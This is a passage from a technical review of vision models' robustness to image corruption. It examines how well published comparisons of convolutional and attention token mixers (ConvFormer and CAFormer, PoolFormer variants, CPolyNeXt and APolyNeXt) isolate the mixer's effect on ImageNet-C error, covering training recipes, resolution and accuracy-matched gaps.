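DeiT-S and PVTv1-S have clean accuracies within 0.04 points of each other, but their mCEs differ by 12.3 points. PVTv1-T, also an attention model, has a higher mCE than ResNet-50 (76.7), while DeiT-T's is 5.6 points lower than ResNet-50's. On the standard measure, the direction of Morrison's result therefore holds for DeiT-T but not for PVTv1-T.

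PVTv2 models have an mCE 14 to 17 points lower than PVTv1 models of similar size. Their clean accuracy is also two to four points higher, so part of the fall in mCE reflects a generally better network. Tian and colleagues attribute the improvement to two changes outside the attention layer. PVTv2 makes its tokens from overlapping patches, and it adds a depthwise convolution to each channel MLP. Both changes let neighbouring positions exchange information outside the token mixer.

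The comparison can also favor convolution. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, comes in the same sizes as Swin, with nearly the same parameter count and amount of computation. In Yu and colleagues' robustness table, its mCE is lower than Swin's by 8.8 points at the tiny size, 1.5 at small and 7.6 at base. Someone who compared only these two families would conclude that convolution is the more robust mixer.

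Rahman and Lee (2023), in *Out of Distribution Performance of State of Art Vision Model*, made the same complaint about unequal sizes and recipes, and set out to compare 58 models in a unified training set-up. They name eight networks trained this way, four of the 29 in their convolutional group and four in their attention group, all with the Adam optimiser and an initial learning rate of 0.01. For most of the rest they used pre-trained weights because training so many models was difficult. Their convolutional table therefore includes a ConvNeXt with 87.8% clean accuracy alongside a TinyNet with 59.9%. The robustness sets they describe are ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-O, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized ImageNet, so the paper provides no evidence on mCE.

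These papers raised the question of whether attention resists corruption better than convolution. They are now mostly of historical interest as evidence on the token mixer, because training recipe, data and layout affected their results by as much as the mixer could have.

### What a controlled swap has to match

A controlled swap changes the token mixer and keeps the rest of the network and its training the same. If any of the following properties differ between the models, the difference in mCE has more than one possible cause.

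- **Stage layout, width and depth.** These decide how many tokens and channels each mixer works on and how many times the network applies it.
- **Parameters and compute.** A larger network is usually more accurate on clean and corrupted images alike, whatever its mixer.
- **Normalisation and activation.** These layers affect how strongly damage in the image changes the scale of the features.
- **Classifier head.** A two-layer head can make more of the same features than a single layer.
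- **Training recipe.** Augmentation matters most here, since a network that sees altered brightness and contrast in training has practised for two of the fifteen corruptions.
- **Random seed.** The seed sets the initial weights, the order of the images and the random augmentations, so two runs of one design end with different errors.

No experiment can satisfy the whole list when the two mixers differ in size. Attention has about 4C² weights per block and pooling has none, so the attention model is larger at equal width and depth, and matching the parameter counts at the same depth requires making it narrower. With attention in every block, each block would have 12C² weights where a pooling block has 8C², so the attention model's width would have to be √(8/12), or about 82%, of the original. Its channel MLPs would also be smaller. Comparing convolution with attention avoids most of this problem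 because the two mixers are nearly equal in size.

Researchers must also choose whether to train both models with the same training recipe or tune the recipe for each. A shared recipe can suit one mixer better and put the other at a disadvantage. Tuning separately avoids this, but then part of the measured difference may come from the recipes. Yu and colleagues faced this choice with CAFormer.

### The swaps among basic mixers

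The earliest candidate for a controlled comparison is the ablation of PoolFormer-S12, a 12-block pooling model from 2021. Replacing its pooling with the identity or with random matrices leaves the layout and the number of trainable weights unchanged. The comparison with the attention variant is less controlled, because size, training settings and normalisation change along with the mixer.

IdentityFormer, RandFormer and PoolFormerV2 are much better matched. Yu and colleagues built each in five sizes, from 12 to 48 blocks. At every size, the three models have the same number of blocks and channels in each stage, the same number of trainable parameters (for example, 30.8 million at the 36-block size, S36) and the same classifier head, a single linear layer after averaging and normalisation. RandFormer adds 0.2 to 0.9 million frozen parameters and at most about 6% more computation.

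Their training recipes are almost identical too. All fifteen models trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training images) at 224 × 224 pixels with the AdamW optimiser, batches of 4,096 images, a peak learning rate of 0.004 and the same augmentations. The one exception in the hyper-parameter table is the rate of stochastic depth, which randomly skips mixers and channel MLPs during training so that tokens pass them only through the residual connection. At the largest size, the peak rate is 0.3 for RandFormer and 0.4 for the other two.

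Yu and colleagues evaluated only ConvFormer and CAFormer on ImageNet-C, so their paper reports no mCE for these fifteen models, the best-matched group. Running them on ImageNet-C would be a nearly clean test of pooling, random mixing and identity.

### ConvFormer and CAFormer

Among the models with published corruption results, ConvFormer and CAFormer come closest to a controlled comparison of token mixers. At each of four sizes, the two models match in the number of blocks and channels at each stage and have the same two-layer classifier head. Their first two stages use the same convolutional mixer. Both were trained for 300 epochs with batches of 4,096 and the same weight decay, augmentations and 20-epoch learning-rate warm-up. Yu and colleagues tested them on ImageNet-C without further training for robustness.

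| Setting (sizes S18 / S36 / M36 / B36) | ConvFormer | CAFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 27 / 40 / 57 / 100 | 26 / 39 / 56 / 99 |
| Compute at 224 × 224 (billion multiply-adds) | 3.9 / 7.6 / 12.8 / 22.6 | 4.1 / 8.0 / 13.2 / 23.2 |
| Optimiser | AdamW | LAMB |
| Peak learning rate | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Peak stochastic depth rate | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.15 / 0.3 / 0.4 / 0.6 |
| Dropout in the classifier head | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.4 / 0.4 / 0.5 |

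The differences in the first two rows are small. At 224 × 224 pixels, CAFormer uses 3 to 5% more computation and slightly fewer parameters. At 384 × 384, attention compares more pairs of tokens, and the gap in computation widens to between 9 and 16%, so the models are better matched at 224 × 224.

The optimiser is the most important difference in the table. Yu and colleagues first tried AdamW for CAFormer too, and noticed that its performance dropped slightly with batches of 4,096 compared with batches of 1,024. They suspected the large batch and switched to LAMB, an optimiser designed for large batches. The two optimisers calculate the same kind of update u for the weights w of a layer but scale it differently:

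$$\text{AdamW:}\quad \Delta w = -\eta\,u \qquad\qquad \text{LAMB:}\quad \Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\lVert w\rVert}{\lVert u\rVert}\,u$$

Here η is the learning rate and the double bars denote the length of a vector. In LAMB's standard form the step always has length η‖w‖, so a rate of 0.008 changes each layer's weight vector by 0.8% of its length. In AdamW the length of the step depends on u, not on the size of the weights. CAFormer's learning rate is twice ConvFormer's as a number, but the two rates are not directly comparable, and using the same number for both models would not have made their training equal.

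Training CAFormer with LAMB avoids the drop it shows under AdamW, which is fair in that each model is trained well. But if LAMB also improved a convolutional model, the comparison would favour CAFormer, because ConvFormer was trained without it. Training ConvFormer with LAMB, or CAFormer with AdamW and batches of 1,024, would remove this uncertainty. Yu and colleagues describe the drop under AdamW only as slight and give no figure. They were judging performance in general, so even if the effect on clean accuracy is small, the effect on mCE is unknown.

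Besides the optimiser and its learning rate, exactly one regularisation setting differs between CAFormer and ConvFormer at each size. At S18 it is the stochastic depth rate. At S36, M36 and B36 it is head dropout, which sets a random share of the head's internal values to zero during training. CAFormer uses it at those sizes and ConvFormer does not. If head dropout makes the larger CAFormers more robust, that gain would look like an advantage of attention, but this could not happen at S18.

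Among the versions pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the M36 pair is even more closely matched. Both models use the same stochastic depth and head dropout in the 90 epochs of pre-training and the 30 epochs of fine-tuning, so their training differs only in optimiser and learning rate. At the other sizes, these two settings match in fine-tuning but not in pre-training. At S18 and S36, ConvFormer pre-trained without stochastic depth, while CAFormer used a peak rate of 0.1. At B36, ConvFormer had a lower stochastic depth rate (0.2 against 0.3) and lower head dropout (0.3 against 0.4). An advantage for attention in the pre-trained M36 pair therefore could not come from unequal dropout or stochastic depth, but at the other sizes it could.

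The separable convolution has an activation function between its two pointwise layers, whereas attention has no such activation but is non-linear through its softmax. Swapping the mixers therefore changes the non-linearity along with attention's global reach and image-dependent weights, so a change in mCE cannot be attributed to any one of these properties.

### Why PoolFormerV2 cannot stand next to ConvFormer

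The published results don't support a single ranking of all five mixers, even though one team built all the models. Published clean accuracy is 81.6% for PoolFormerV2-S36 and 84.1% for ConvFormer-S36. Both models have 36 blocks and the same four channel widths, but they differ in several ways besides the mixer.

PoolFormerV2-S36 has 6, 6, 18 and 6 blocks in its four stages, while ConvFormer-S36 has 3, 12, 18 and 3. PoolFormerV2 has one linear layer in its head and ConvFormer has two. ConvFormer also has 30% more parameters (40 million against 30.8 million) and needs 52% more computation. It is trained with 20 epochs of warm-up and a stochastic depth rate of 0.3, compared with 5 epochs and 0.2 for PoolFormerV2. The two families probably use different forms of layer normalisation too. At the M36 size, the widths also differ, with 768 channels in the last stage of PoolFormerV2 and 576 in that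 of ConvFormer.

The pointwise layers inside the convolutional mixer would confound the comparison even if all of this matched. The mixers of ConvFormer-S36 contain about 12.2 million weights, of which about 11.4 million combine channels within a token and only about 0.9 million move information between positions. Replacing pooling with this mixer therefore adds both a learned spatial filter and half as many channel-mixing weights as the channel MLPs already have. Either addition could explain the 2.5-point gain in clean accuracy.

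A cleaner test would keep ConvFormer's two pointwise layers and replace only the 7 × 7 depthwise filter between them with a fixed average, so that only the spatial weights change.

### One training run per model

Yu and colleagues report one figure per model, with no spread over repeated training runs, so an unknown part of any difference between two models in clean accuracy or mCE is due to chance. Among the models trained from scratch at 224 × 224, CAFormer's mCE is 2.4 to 4.3 points lower than ConvFormer's, but the comparison at each model size uses only one training run per model.

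The results for random mixing show why a single run can mislead. RandFormer beats IdentityFormer in clean accuracy by 2.0, 0.6, 0.2, 1.2 and 1.0 points, from the smallest size to the largest. Pooling's advantage over IdentityFormer changes far more smoothly, from 3.4 points to 2.5, 2.3, 2.2 and 2.2. RandFormer's uneven gains may reflect ordinary variation between runs or the particular random matrices each model drew, and these explanations can't be distinguished with only one draw per model.

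For ConvFormer and CAFormer, a set of ablations partly substitutes for repeated seeds. To test their activation function and other components, Yu and colleagues retrained the S18 versions of both models in twelve variants, changing the same component in both each time. With the original pair, this gives thirteen comparisons of convolution and attention. CAFormer has the higher clean accuracy in all thirteen, by 0.2 to 1.0 points, with a mean lead of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.23.

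The spread includes real effects of the changed components, so it probably overstates how much results vary by chance between runs. The sign is the same across the thirteen pairs, which makes it very unlikely that the lead on clean images comes from one lucky seed. However, every pair has the same difference in optimiser, so the comparisons cannot separate the effect of the optimiser from that of attention. The ablation also reports only clean accuracy. None of these experiments measures how much mCE varies between runs of the same model, so a lead of 2.4 points deserves less confidence than one of 4.3.

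### How well each comparison isolates the mixer

The grades below concern control only. A well-controlled comparison without ImageNet-C results still gives no information on corruption error.

| Comparison | What else changes | ImageNet-C results | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny and ResNet-50, Morrison and colleagues | Layout, size, recipe | Yes, two severities | Very weak |
| ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 with extra data, Benz and colleagues | Layout, size, training data, recipe; clean accuracy nearly equal | Yes | Weak |
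| CycleMLP-S and Swin-S, Chen and colleagues | Details of the architecture; one row probably mislabelled | Yes | Weak |
| PVTv1 and PVTv2, Tian and colleagues | Patch embedding and channel MLP; both use attention | Yes | Not a mixer swap |
| 58 models, Rahman and Lee | Layout and size; recipe for most models | No | Weak |
| PoolFormer-S12: pooling and identity | Nothing in layout or trainable weights | No | Good |
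| PoolFormer-S12: pooling and attention | 4.6 million parameters, batch size, learning rate, normalisation | No | Moderate |
| IdentityFormer, RandFormer and PoolFormerV2 | Frozen matrices in RandFormer; one stochastic depth rate | No | Very good |
| PoolFormerV2 and ConvFormer | Layout, head, size, compute, recipe, channel mixing | ConvFormer only | Weak |
| ConvFormer and CAFormer, ImageNet-1K only | Optimiser, learning rate, one regularisation setting per size | Yes | Good |
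| ConvFormer and CAFormer, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K | Optimiser, learning rate; stochastic depth in pre-training at S18, S36 and B36; head dropout in pre-training at B36 | Yes | Good; M36 is the closest match with mCE |

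## Corruption error when attention replaces convolution in the last two stages

CAFormer has a lower mCE than ConvFormer in all sixteen comparisons that Yu and colleagues published. These cover four model sizes, with and without ImageNet-21K pre-training, at 224 × 224 and 384 × 384 pixels. The paper's text compares both networks with competitors such as Swin and ConvNeXt but does not discuss the mCE difference between CAFormer and ConvFormer. The raw gaps below are ConvFormer's mCE minus CAFormer's at the same size.

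### The sixteen raw gaps

| Training data | Pixels | Size | Clean accuracy, ConvFormer | Clean accuracy, CAFormer | mCE, ConvFormer | mCE, CAFormer | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 224 | S18 | 83.0% | 83.6% | 51.7 | 47.4 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet-1K | 224 | S36 | 84.1% | 84.5% | 47.1 | 44.7 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet-1K | 224 | M36 | 84.5% | 85.2% | 46.5 | 42.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet-1K | 224 | B36 | 84.8% | 85.5% | 46.3 | 42.6 | 3.7 |
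| ImageNet-1K | 384 | S18 | 84.4% | 85.0% | 51.0 | 46.1 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet-1K | 384 | S36 | 85.4% | 85.7% | 47.7 | 42.7 | 5.0 |
| ImageNet-1K | 384 | M36 | 85.6% | 86.2% | 48.4 | 41.7 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet-1K | 384 | B36 | 85.7% | 86.4% | 48.1 | 42.8 | 5.3 |
| With ImageNet-21K | 224 | S18 | 83.7% | 84.1% | 47.5 | 44.8 | 2.7 |
| With ImageNet-21K | 224 | S36 | 85.4% | 85.8% | 41.0 | 38.5 | 2.5 |
| With ImageNet-21K | 224 | M36 | 86.1% | 86.6% | 38.4 | 35.2 | 3.2 |
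| With ImageNet-21K | 224 | B36 | 87.0% | 87.4% | 35.0 | 31.8 | 3.2 |
| With ImageNet-21K | 384 | S18 | 85.0% | 85.4% | 47.2 | 43.3 | 3.9 |
| With ImageNet-21K | 384 | S36 | 86.4% | 86.9% | 41.3 | 36.8 | 4.5 |
| With ImageNet-21K | 384 | M36 | 86.9% | 87.5% | 39.0 | 33.9 | 5.1 |
| With ImageNet-21K | 384 | B36 | 87.6% | 88.1% | 35.8 | 30.8 | 5.0 |

For the models trained only on ImageNet-1K and tested at 224 pixels, the raw mCE gap averages 3.6 points. At roughly 0.77 points of accuracy per point of mCE, the four gaps correspond to 1.8 to 3.3 points of accuracy, or about 900 to 1,700 of the 50,000 photographs in an average corrupted set. On clean photographs, CAFormer leads by only 0.4 to 0.7 points of accuracy.

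The gap does not grow or shrink steadily with model size. It is widest at S18, narrowest at S36, and in between at the two largest sizes. Head dropout cannot explain the gap at S18, because only the larger pairs differ in it.

The table's sixteen rows come from only eight pairs of initial training runs, because each 384-pixel model trained only on ImageNet-1K started from the weights of the 224-pixel model, and each pre-trained network supplied the starting point for two rows. If the two mixers were equally good and each pair were a fair coin toss, the probability that all eight would favour the same mixer would be 2/256, or 0.8%. Luck with random seeds is therefore a poor explanation for the direction of the gap, but the optimiser could still explain it, since it differs in the same way in every pair.

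Pre-training narrows the average mCE gap between ConvFormer and CAFormer at 224 pixels from 3.6 to 2.9 points, partly because less error remains. At B36, CAFormer's advantage falls from 3.7 to 3.2 points but grows from 8.0% to 9.1% of ConvFormer's mCE. At S18, the gap also shrinks as a percentage, from 8.3% to 5.7%, while at M36 it barely changes (8.4% to 8.3%). The most closely matched pair, the pre-trained M36 models, has a gap of 3.2 points at 224 pixels and 5.1 at 384.

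### Higher resolution widens the gap

Yu and colleagues made the 384-pixel ImageNet-1K models by training the finished 224-pixel models for another 30 epochs on larger images. Clean accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.4 points in both families, and the two families' gains differ by at most 0.1 points at each model size. Corruption error changed differently. The next table gives the change in mCE from 224 to 384 pixels (negative numbers are improvements).

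| Size | ConvFormer, ImageNet-1K | CAFormer, ImageNet-1K | ConvFormer, pre-trained | CAFormer, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S18 | −0.7 | −1.3 | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| S36 | +0.6 | −2.0 | +0.3 | −1.7 |
| M36 | +1.9 | −0.9 | +0.6 | −1.3 |
| B36 | +1.8 | +0.2 | +0.8 | −1.0 |

The three larger ConvFormers did worse on corrupted images but better on clean ones. Seven of the eight CAFormers improved on both. The raw gap widened in all eight cases, by 0.6 to 2.8 points.

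For the extra 30 epochs of the ImageNet-1K models, Yu and colleagues changed the resolution, but they also switched off Mixup and CutMix, two augmentations that combine pairs of training images, and tested a running average of the weights instead of the final weights. Either of these additional changes could affect mCE. The pre-trained models don't have this problem because their 224-pixel and 384-pixel versions were both fine-tuned for 30 epochs with the same settings. Their gaps still widen by 1.2 to 2.0 points, so the extra training cannot be the whole cause. The extra training may explain why the ConvFormers' mCE rises less in the pre-trained models.

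The widest gap in the main table, 6.7 points at M36, may partly reflect different fine-tuning settings. For fine-tuning at 384 pixels, the M36 ConvFormer had a higher stochastic depth rate than the M36 CAFormer (0.8 against 0.7) and more head dropout (0.5 against 0.4). The two models had the same values for both settings at the other three sizes, where the gap at 384 pixels is between 4.9 and 5.3 points.

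Swin and ConvNeXt show a similar split in the same robustness table. When resolution increases from 224 to 384 pixels, the mCE of Swin-B, an attention network, falls from 54.4 to 49.4, while the mCE of ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network of the same size, rises from 46.8 to 48.6. With pre-training, Swin-B falls from 42.0 to 37.8 and ConvNeXt-B rises from 41.9 to 43.1, so the two are nearly equal at 224 pixels but 5.3 points apart at 384. The two smallest ConvNeXts improve slightly with resolution, as the smallest ConvFormer does. Swin and ConvNeXt differ in much more than their mixers, so this comparison only supports the pattern already seen in the matched pairs.

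The earlier paper *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) seems to conflict with this result. It reports that raising the test resolution and fine-tuning to it helps across a large range of models and pre-training datasets. But it used the best of eight resolutions between 64 and 768 pixels for each model, while Yu and colleagues fixed the higher resolution at 384, which may suit some networks better than others.

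### How ImageNet-C images reach a 384-pixel network

Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute ImageNet-C as pre-generated JPEG files at the standard 224 × 224 pixels. They strongly prefer that researchers use these files instead of generating the corruptions themselves, so that everyone tests on identical images. To test a network with 384-pixel inputs on these files, a researcher must enlarge them by a factor of 1.71.

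Yu and colleagues do not state how they resized the images. They write that they follow ConvNeXt's evaluation, but *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) gives only the general cropping rule, which keeps the central 87.5% of the image's width and height at 224 pixels and the whole image at 384. The front-page instructions in sail-sg's repository cover testing only on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

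If Yu and colleagues applied that rule to the stored files, then at 224 pixels they would have enlarged each file to 256 pixels and cut off the border, leaving 77% of the area. At 384 pixels they would have enlarged the complete file. That adds pixels but no detail, and it turns noise that varied from pixel to pixel into patches about 1.7 pixels wide. In the clean test, the 384-pixel version of a photograph usually does contain finer detail than the 224-pixel version. This could be why higher resolution helps so much more on clean images than on corrupted ones.

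Resizing a corrupted image can change the corruption. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) required images of 64 × 64 pixels. It used the ready-made Tiny-ImageNet-C because shrinking ImageNet-C images might have altered the intended corruptions.

Resizing should not favour either mixer within a given resolution, provided that both models of a pair received the same images. The 5.0-point gap at S36, for example, is as valid a comparison as the 2.4-point gap. It is uncertain why the gap changes from 2.4 to 5.0 points.

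Enlarged JPEG files cannot fully explain why the two mixers respond differently to resolution, because the difference also appears on ImageNet-Sketch, whose drawings have no added corruption and do not come from the ImageNet-C files. The three larger ConvFormers trained on ImageNet-1K also lost accuracy there at 384 pixels, by 0.6 to 0.7 points, while CAFormer gained 2.2 points at S36 and 1.9 at M36 and stayed level at B36. Among the pre-trained models of these sizes, ConvFormer gained at most 0.2 points and CAFormer gained 1.3 to 1.8.

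The fixed size of the convolution filter is another possible explanation. In stage 3, a 7 × 7 filter spans 112 pixels of the network's input at either resolution, but when a file is enlarged from 224 to 384 pixels, that span covers only 65 pixels of the original. Attention still reaches the whole image. ConvFormer's filters therefore cover a smaller share of the image in the stages where the two networks differ. However, ConvFormer still gained as much clean accuracy as CAFormer, so reach would have to matter more for damaged or unusual images than for ordinary ones. Fine-tuning a ConvFormer with 12 × 12 or 13 × 13 filters at 384 pixels would test this.

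### ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

Attention's advantage ranges from large to none on the three test sets without corruption. Each entry below is CAFormer's accuracy minus ConvFormer's, in percentage points, across the four model sizes.

| Training data and pixels | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, 224 | 7.7 to 8.4 | 0.0 to 2.8 | 0.4 to 3.0 |
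| ImageNet-1K, 384 | 6.6 to 7.2 | 0.6 to 2.8 | 1.5 to 3.9 |
| With ImageNet-21K, 224 | 4.8 to 9.9 | 0.7 to 3.0 | −0.2 to 0.9 |
| With ImageNet-21K, 384 | 5.4 to 8.2 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 0.4 to 1.9 |

At the S18 size, with ImageNet-1K training and 224-pixel images, ConvFormer correctly classifies 25.3% of ImageNet-A and CAFormer 33.5%, a difference of about 615 of the 7,500 photographs. Both models score 48.7% on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions.

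A better network improves results by very different amounts on these test sets, so the raw differences can't be compared directly. The improvement from ConvFormer-S18 to the deeper ConvFormer-S36 can serve as a reference for each set. It is 7.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.1 points on ImageNet-R, and a 4.6-point reduction in mCE on ImageNet-C. Replacing convolution with attention at S18 improves ImageNet-A results by slightly more than this, ImageNet-C results by slightly less, and ImageNet-R results not at all. The equal scores on ImageNet-R argue against the idea that attention helps with every kind of unfamiliar image, although CAFormer leads on that set by 2.8 points at B36.

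The images in ImageNet-A were selected because a convolutional network misclassified them. This selection might explain part of the large difference on that dataset, but it does not consistently put convolutional networks behind attention-based ones. With ImageNet-1K training at 224 pixels, ConvNeXt is more accurate than Swin on ImageNet-A at the tiny size (24.2% against 21.6%) and the base size (36.7% against 35.8%), and 1.1 points less accurate at the small size.

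Raising the resolution to 384 pixels increases ConvFormer-S18's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 25.3% to 42.0%, but improves its mCE on ImageNet-C by only 0.7 points. CAFormer gains slightly less than ConvFormer on ImageNet-A, so its lead there narrows at all four sizes of the ImageNet-1K models. Attention therefore does not always benefit more from larger images, even though CAFormer's lead on ImageNet-C widens.

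### A second pair of families: CPolyNeXt and APolyNeXt

*Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (Wang, Gregory and Chrysos, 2026) examines whether vision networks need activation functions such as StarReLU. It introduces another convolutional family and another hybrid with attention, both built on the four-stage MetaFormer plan. Networks without activation functions consist mostly of additions and multiplications, so they are easier to run on encrypted data.

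Their replacement for the activation is the Hadamard product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and is written ⊙ below. In the channel MLP, two linear layers process the same token x, and the network multiplies their results:

$$\text{PolyMLP}(x) = W_o\big((W_a x) \odot (W_b x)\big)$$

Each output entry is a degree-two polynomial in the token's entries, apart from a normalisation step that the formula omits. Stacking such layers raises the degree without any activation function.

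The convolutional mixer, PolyConv, applies two depthwise filters to the same features and multiplies the results:

$$h = W_{\text{in}}x, \qquad y = W_{\text{out}}\,K\big(K_c(h) \odot \text{flip}(K_f(h))\big)$$

K_c is a coarse 5 × 5 filter with weights at every second position, so it spans 9 × 9 cells. K_f is a fine 3 × 3 filter, and "flip" reverses the order of its channels. K is a final 3 × 3 filter that combines the products.

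The attention mixer, PolyAttn, replaces the exponential function of softmax with a fourth power:

$$A = (s\,QK^{\top} + 1)^4, \qquad \hat{A}_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_k A_{ik}}$$

Here, s is a learned scale, and the second step makes each row of weights add up to one. A token pair whose scaled score is 1 gets 16 times the weight of a pair with a score of 0, compared with 2.7 times under softmax. The queries and keys share one projection matrix, and depthwise convolutions add local context to the queries, keys and values.

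CPolyNeXt uses PolyConv in all four stages, while APolyNeXt replaces it with PolyAttn in the last two, just as CAFormer combines convolution with attention. Wang and colleagues trained both on ImageNet-1K at 224 pixels and tested three sizes on ImageNet-C without further training. The last column gives the raw gap between ConvFormer and CAFormer at the nearest size.

| Size | Parameters, C / A (millions) | Clean accuracy, C / A | mCE, CPolyNeXt | mCE, APolyNeXt | Raw gap | ConvFormer–CAFormer gap |
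|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 26 / 26 | 83.9% / 84.3% | 47.9 | 45.0 | 2.9 | 4.3 (S18) |
| B | 40 / 41 | 84.7% / 84.9% | 44.5 | 42.7 | 1.8 | 2.4 (S36) |
| L | 57 / 57 | 84.9% / 85.2% | 42.5 | 42.9 | −0.4 | 3.9 (M36) |

As in the MetaFormer pairs, the model with attention has lower corruption error at sizes S and B, but at L its error is slightly higher. All three gaps are smaller than in the MetaFormer pairs, with an average of 1.4 points against 3.5. The reversal at L corresponds to about 0.3 points of accuracy, or 150 photographs in 50,000, and Wang and colleagues give a single figure per model, so another pair of training runs could easily change its direction. It is harder to dismiss the fact that attention has no clear advantage at L, because APolyNeXt's lead on ImageNet-A also shrinks with size, from 4.5 points at S to 2.7 at B and 0.9 at L.

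APolyNeXt's mCE stops falling between B and L, while CPolyNeXt's falls by another 2.0 points. CPolyNeXt-L also leads APolyNeXt-L on ImageNet-R, by 0.5 points. On ImageNet-C, CPolyNeXt-S's mCE is 0.5 points higher than CAFormer-S18's, and APolyNeXt-L's is 0.3 points higher than CAFormer-M36's. These two results are exceptions to the claim by Wang and colleagues that their networks are more robust than all MetaFormer models of comparable size.

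### Why the polynomial pair may have a smaller gap

CPolyNeXt and APolyNeXt have the same channel widths, number of blocks and channel MLPs, but their training differs. As in the MetaFormer pairs, the convolutional model trains with AdamW and the attention model with LAMB. The peak learning rate is 0.004 for CPolyNeXt and 0.002 for APolyNeXt. At these sizes, only CPolyNeXt has a warm-up, which lasts five epochs. APolyNeXt has higher stochastic depth rates (0.25, 0.40 and 0.55, compared with 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50) and, at size L, more dropout. It also uses 6 to 10% more computation.

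Some of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the mixers themselves, since PolyConv and PolyAttn have more in common than the MetaFormer mixers do:

- PolyAttn contains depthwise convolutions, so APolyNeXt adds attention to local filtering in the last two stages. CAFormer's blocks in those stages have no convolution.
- PolyConv reaches 11 × 11 cells once the final filter has widened the 9 × 9 span. In the middle of the stage 3 grid, that covers 121 of 196 tokens, or 62%, compared with 25% for ConvFormer's filter.
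- PolyConv multiplies one filtered copy of the image by another. The effect of one filter therefore depends on the image content, which in the MetaFormer pairs is true only of attention.

Depth may also reduce the need for attention. Wang and colleagues use narrow tokens and 65, 84 and 96 pairs of mixer and channel MLP at sizes S, B and L, compared with 18 or 36 in the MetaFormer models. With more convolution blocks, information has more chances to pass between distant tokens. The polynomial gap shrinks as depth grows, but width and regularisation also grow, so comparing the three sizes cannot show that depth is the cause.

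The experiments that could separate these explanations measured only clean accuracy. Replacing PolyAttn with standard attention in the tiny APolyNeXt lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, whereas restoring softmax alone lowered it by 0.1. Wang and colleagues conclude that the shared projection and the depthwise convolutions matter more than the polynomial formula. They also replaced CAFormer-S18's mixers with PolyConv and PolyAttn, keeping the rest of the architecture and the training recipe, and accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.3 points. Measuring mCE for those hybrids would show whether the new mixers or the rest of the PolyNeXt design lower corruption error.

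In another of their tests, CPolyNeXt-S lost 0.2 points of clean accuracy and APolyNeXt-S lost 0.4 when trained with ConvFormer's optimiser settings, which reduced the attention model's lead from 0.4 to 0.2 points. In the same series, they retrained ConvFormer-S18 and CAFormer-S18 with their original recipes and obtained 82.9% and 83.5%. This reproduces the published 0.6-point lead on clean images, but the mCE gap has not been independently replicated.

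Across the two studies, a convolutional network reaches nearly the same mCE as CAFormer at all three sizes, which limits how much of a low mCE can be credited to attention. CPolyNeXt, which has no attention, has an mCE 3.8, 2.6 and 4.0 points lower than the ConvFormer of similar size. CAFormer's mCE is 4.3, 2.4 and 3.9 points lower than that of the same three ConvFormers. CPolyNeXt differs from ConvFormer in its convolution, channel MLP, depth and training recipe, so its improvement can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

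## The same models compared at equal clean accuracy

CAFormer is also more accurate than ConvFormer on clean photographs, by 0.3 to 0.7 points at equal size. Networks that do better on clean images usually do better on corrupted ones too, so part of CAFormer's lower mCE may come from its higher clean accuracy. The accuracy-matched gap excludes that part by comparing a ConvFormer and a CAFormer with the same clean accuracy, whatever their sizes. It is the ConvFormer's mCE minus the CAFormer's.

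### Two models at 84.5%

Among the models trained only on ImageNet-1K and tested at 224 pixels, ConvFormer-M36 and CAFormer-S36 both reach 84.5% clean accuracy. Their mCEs are 46.5 and 44.7, a gap of 1.8 points, or about 1.4 points of accuracy on corrupted images. CAFormer-S36 has the lower error despite having 39 million parameters to ConvFormer-M36's 57 million and using 38% less computation. ConvFormer-S36 is 0.4 points less accurate than CAFormer-S36 on clean images, and its mCE is 2.4 points higher. Matching on clean accuracy therefore removes about a quarter of the gap in this case.

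Matching clean accuracy removes more than half of CAFormer-S36's lead on ImageNet-A. It leads ConvFormer-S36 by 7.7 points but leads ConvFormer-M36, which matches its clean accuracy, by only 3.3. The images in ImageNet-A were chosen because ResNet-50 got them wrong. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that once a network is more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra point of clean accuracy brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, so a small lead on clean images becomes a large one there.

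### Effective robustness and relative mCE

Taori and colleagues argued that researchers should control for clean accuracy whenever they measure robustness. In their example, one model falls from 80% accuracy to 75% when the test images change, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still slightly more accurate on the changed images, but they would call the first more robust because it loses 5 points instead of 14. They define the effective robustness of a model f as

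$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the changed images, and β is the value of acc₂ to expect from a model with that acc₁. To estimate β, they fitted a straight line to models with ordinary training, which make up 78 of the 204 in their study. They first converted the accuracies p to logits, log(p/(1 − p)), which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%.

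The accuracy-matched gap uses the same idea with a narrower baseline, comparing CAFormer only with ConvFormers, and is measured in points of mCE instead of accuracy. When two models have exactly the same clean accuracy, β is the same for both and cancels out of the difference, so the 1.8-point gap at 84.5% does not depend on the choice of baseline.

Relative mCE subtracts each network's clean error, which corrects for clean accuracy only if each point gained on clean images brings one point on corrupted images. From ConvFormer-S18 to ConvFormer-S36, clean accuracy rises by 1.1 points, but mCE falls by 4.6, which is about 3.5 points of accuracy on corrupted images. The 2.4 points beyond the clean gain would appear as extra robustness in relative mCE, although both networks use the same mixer.

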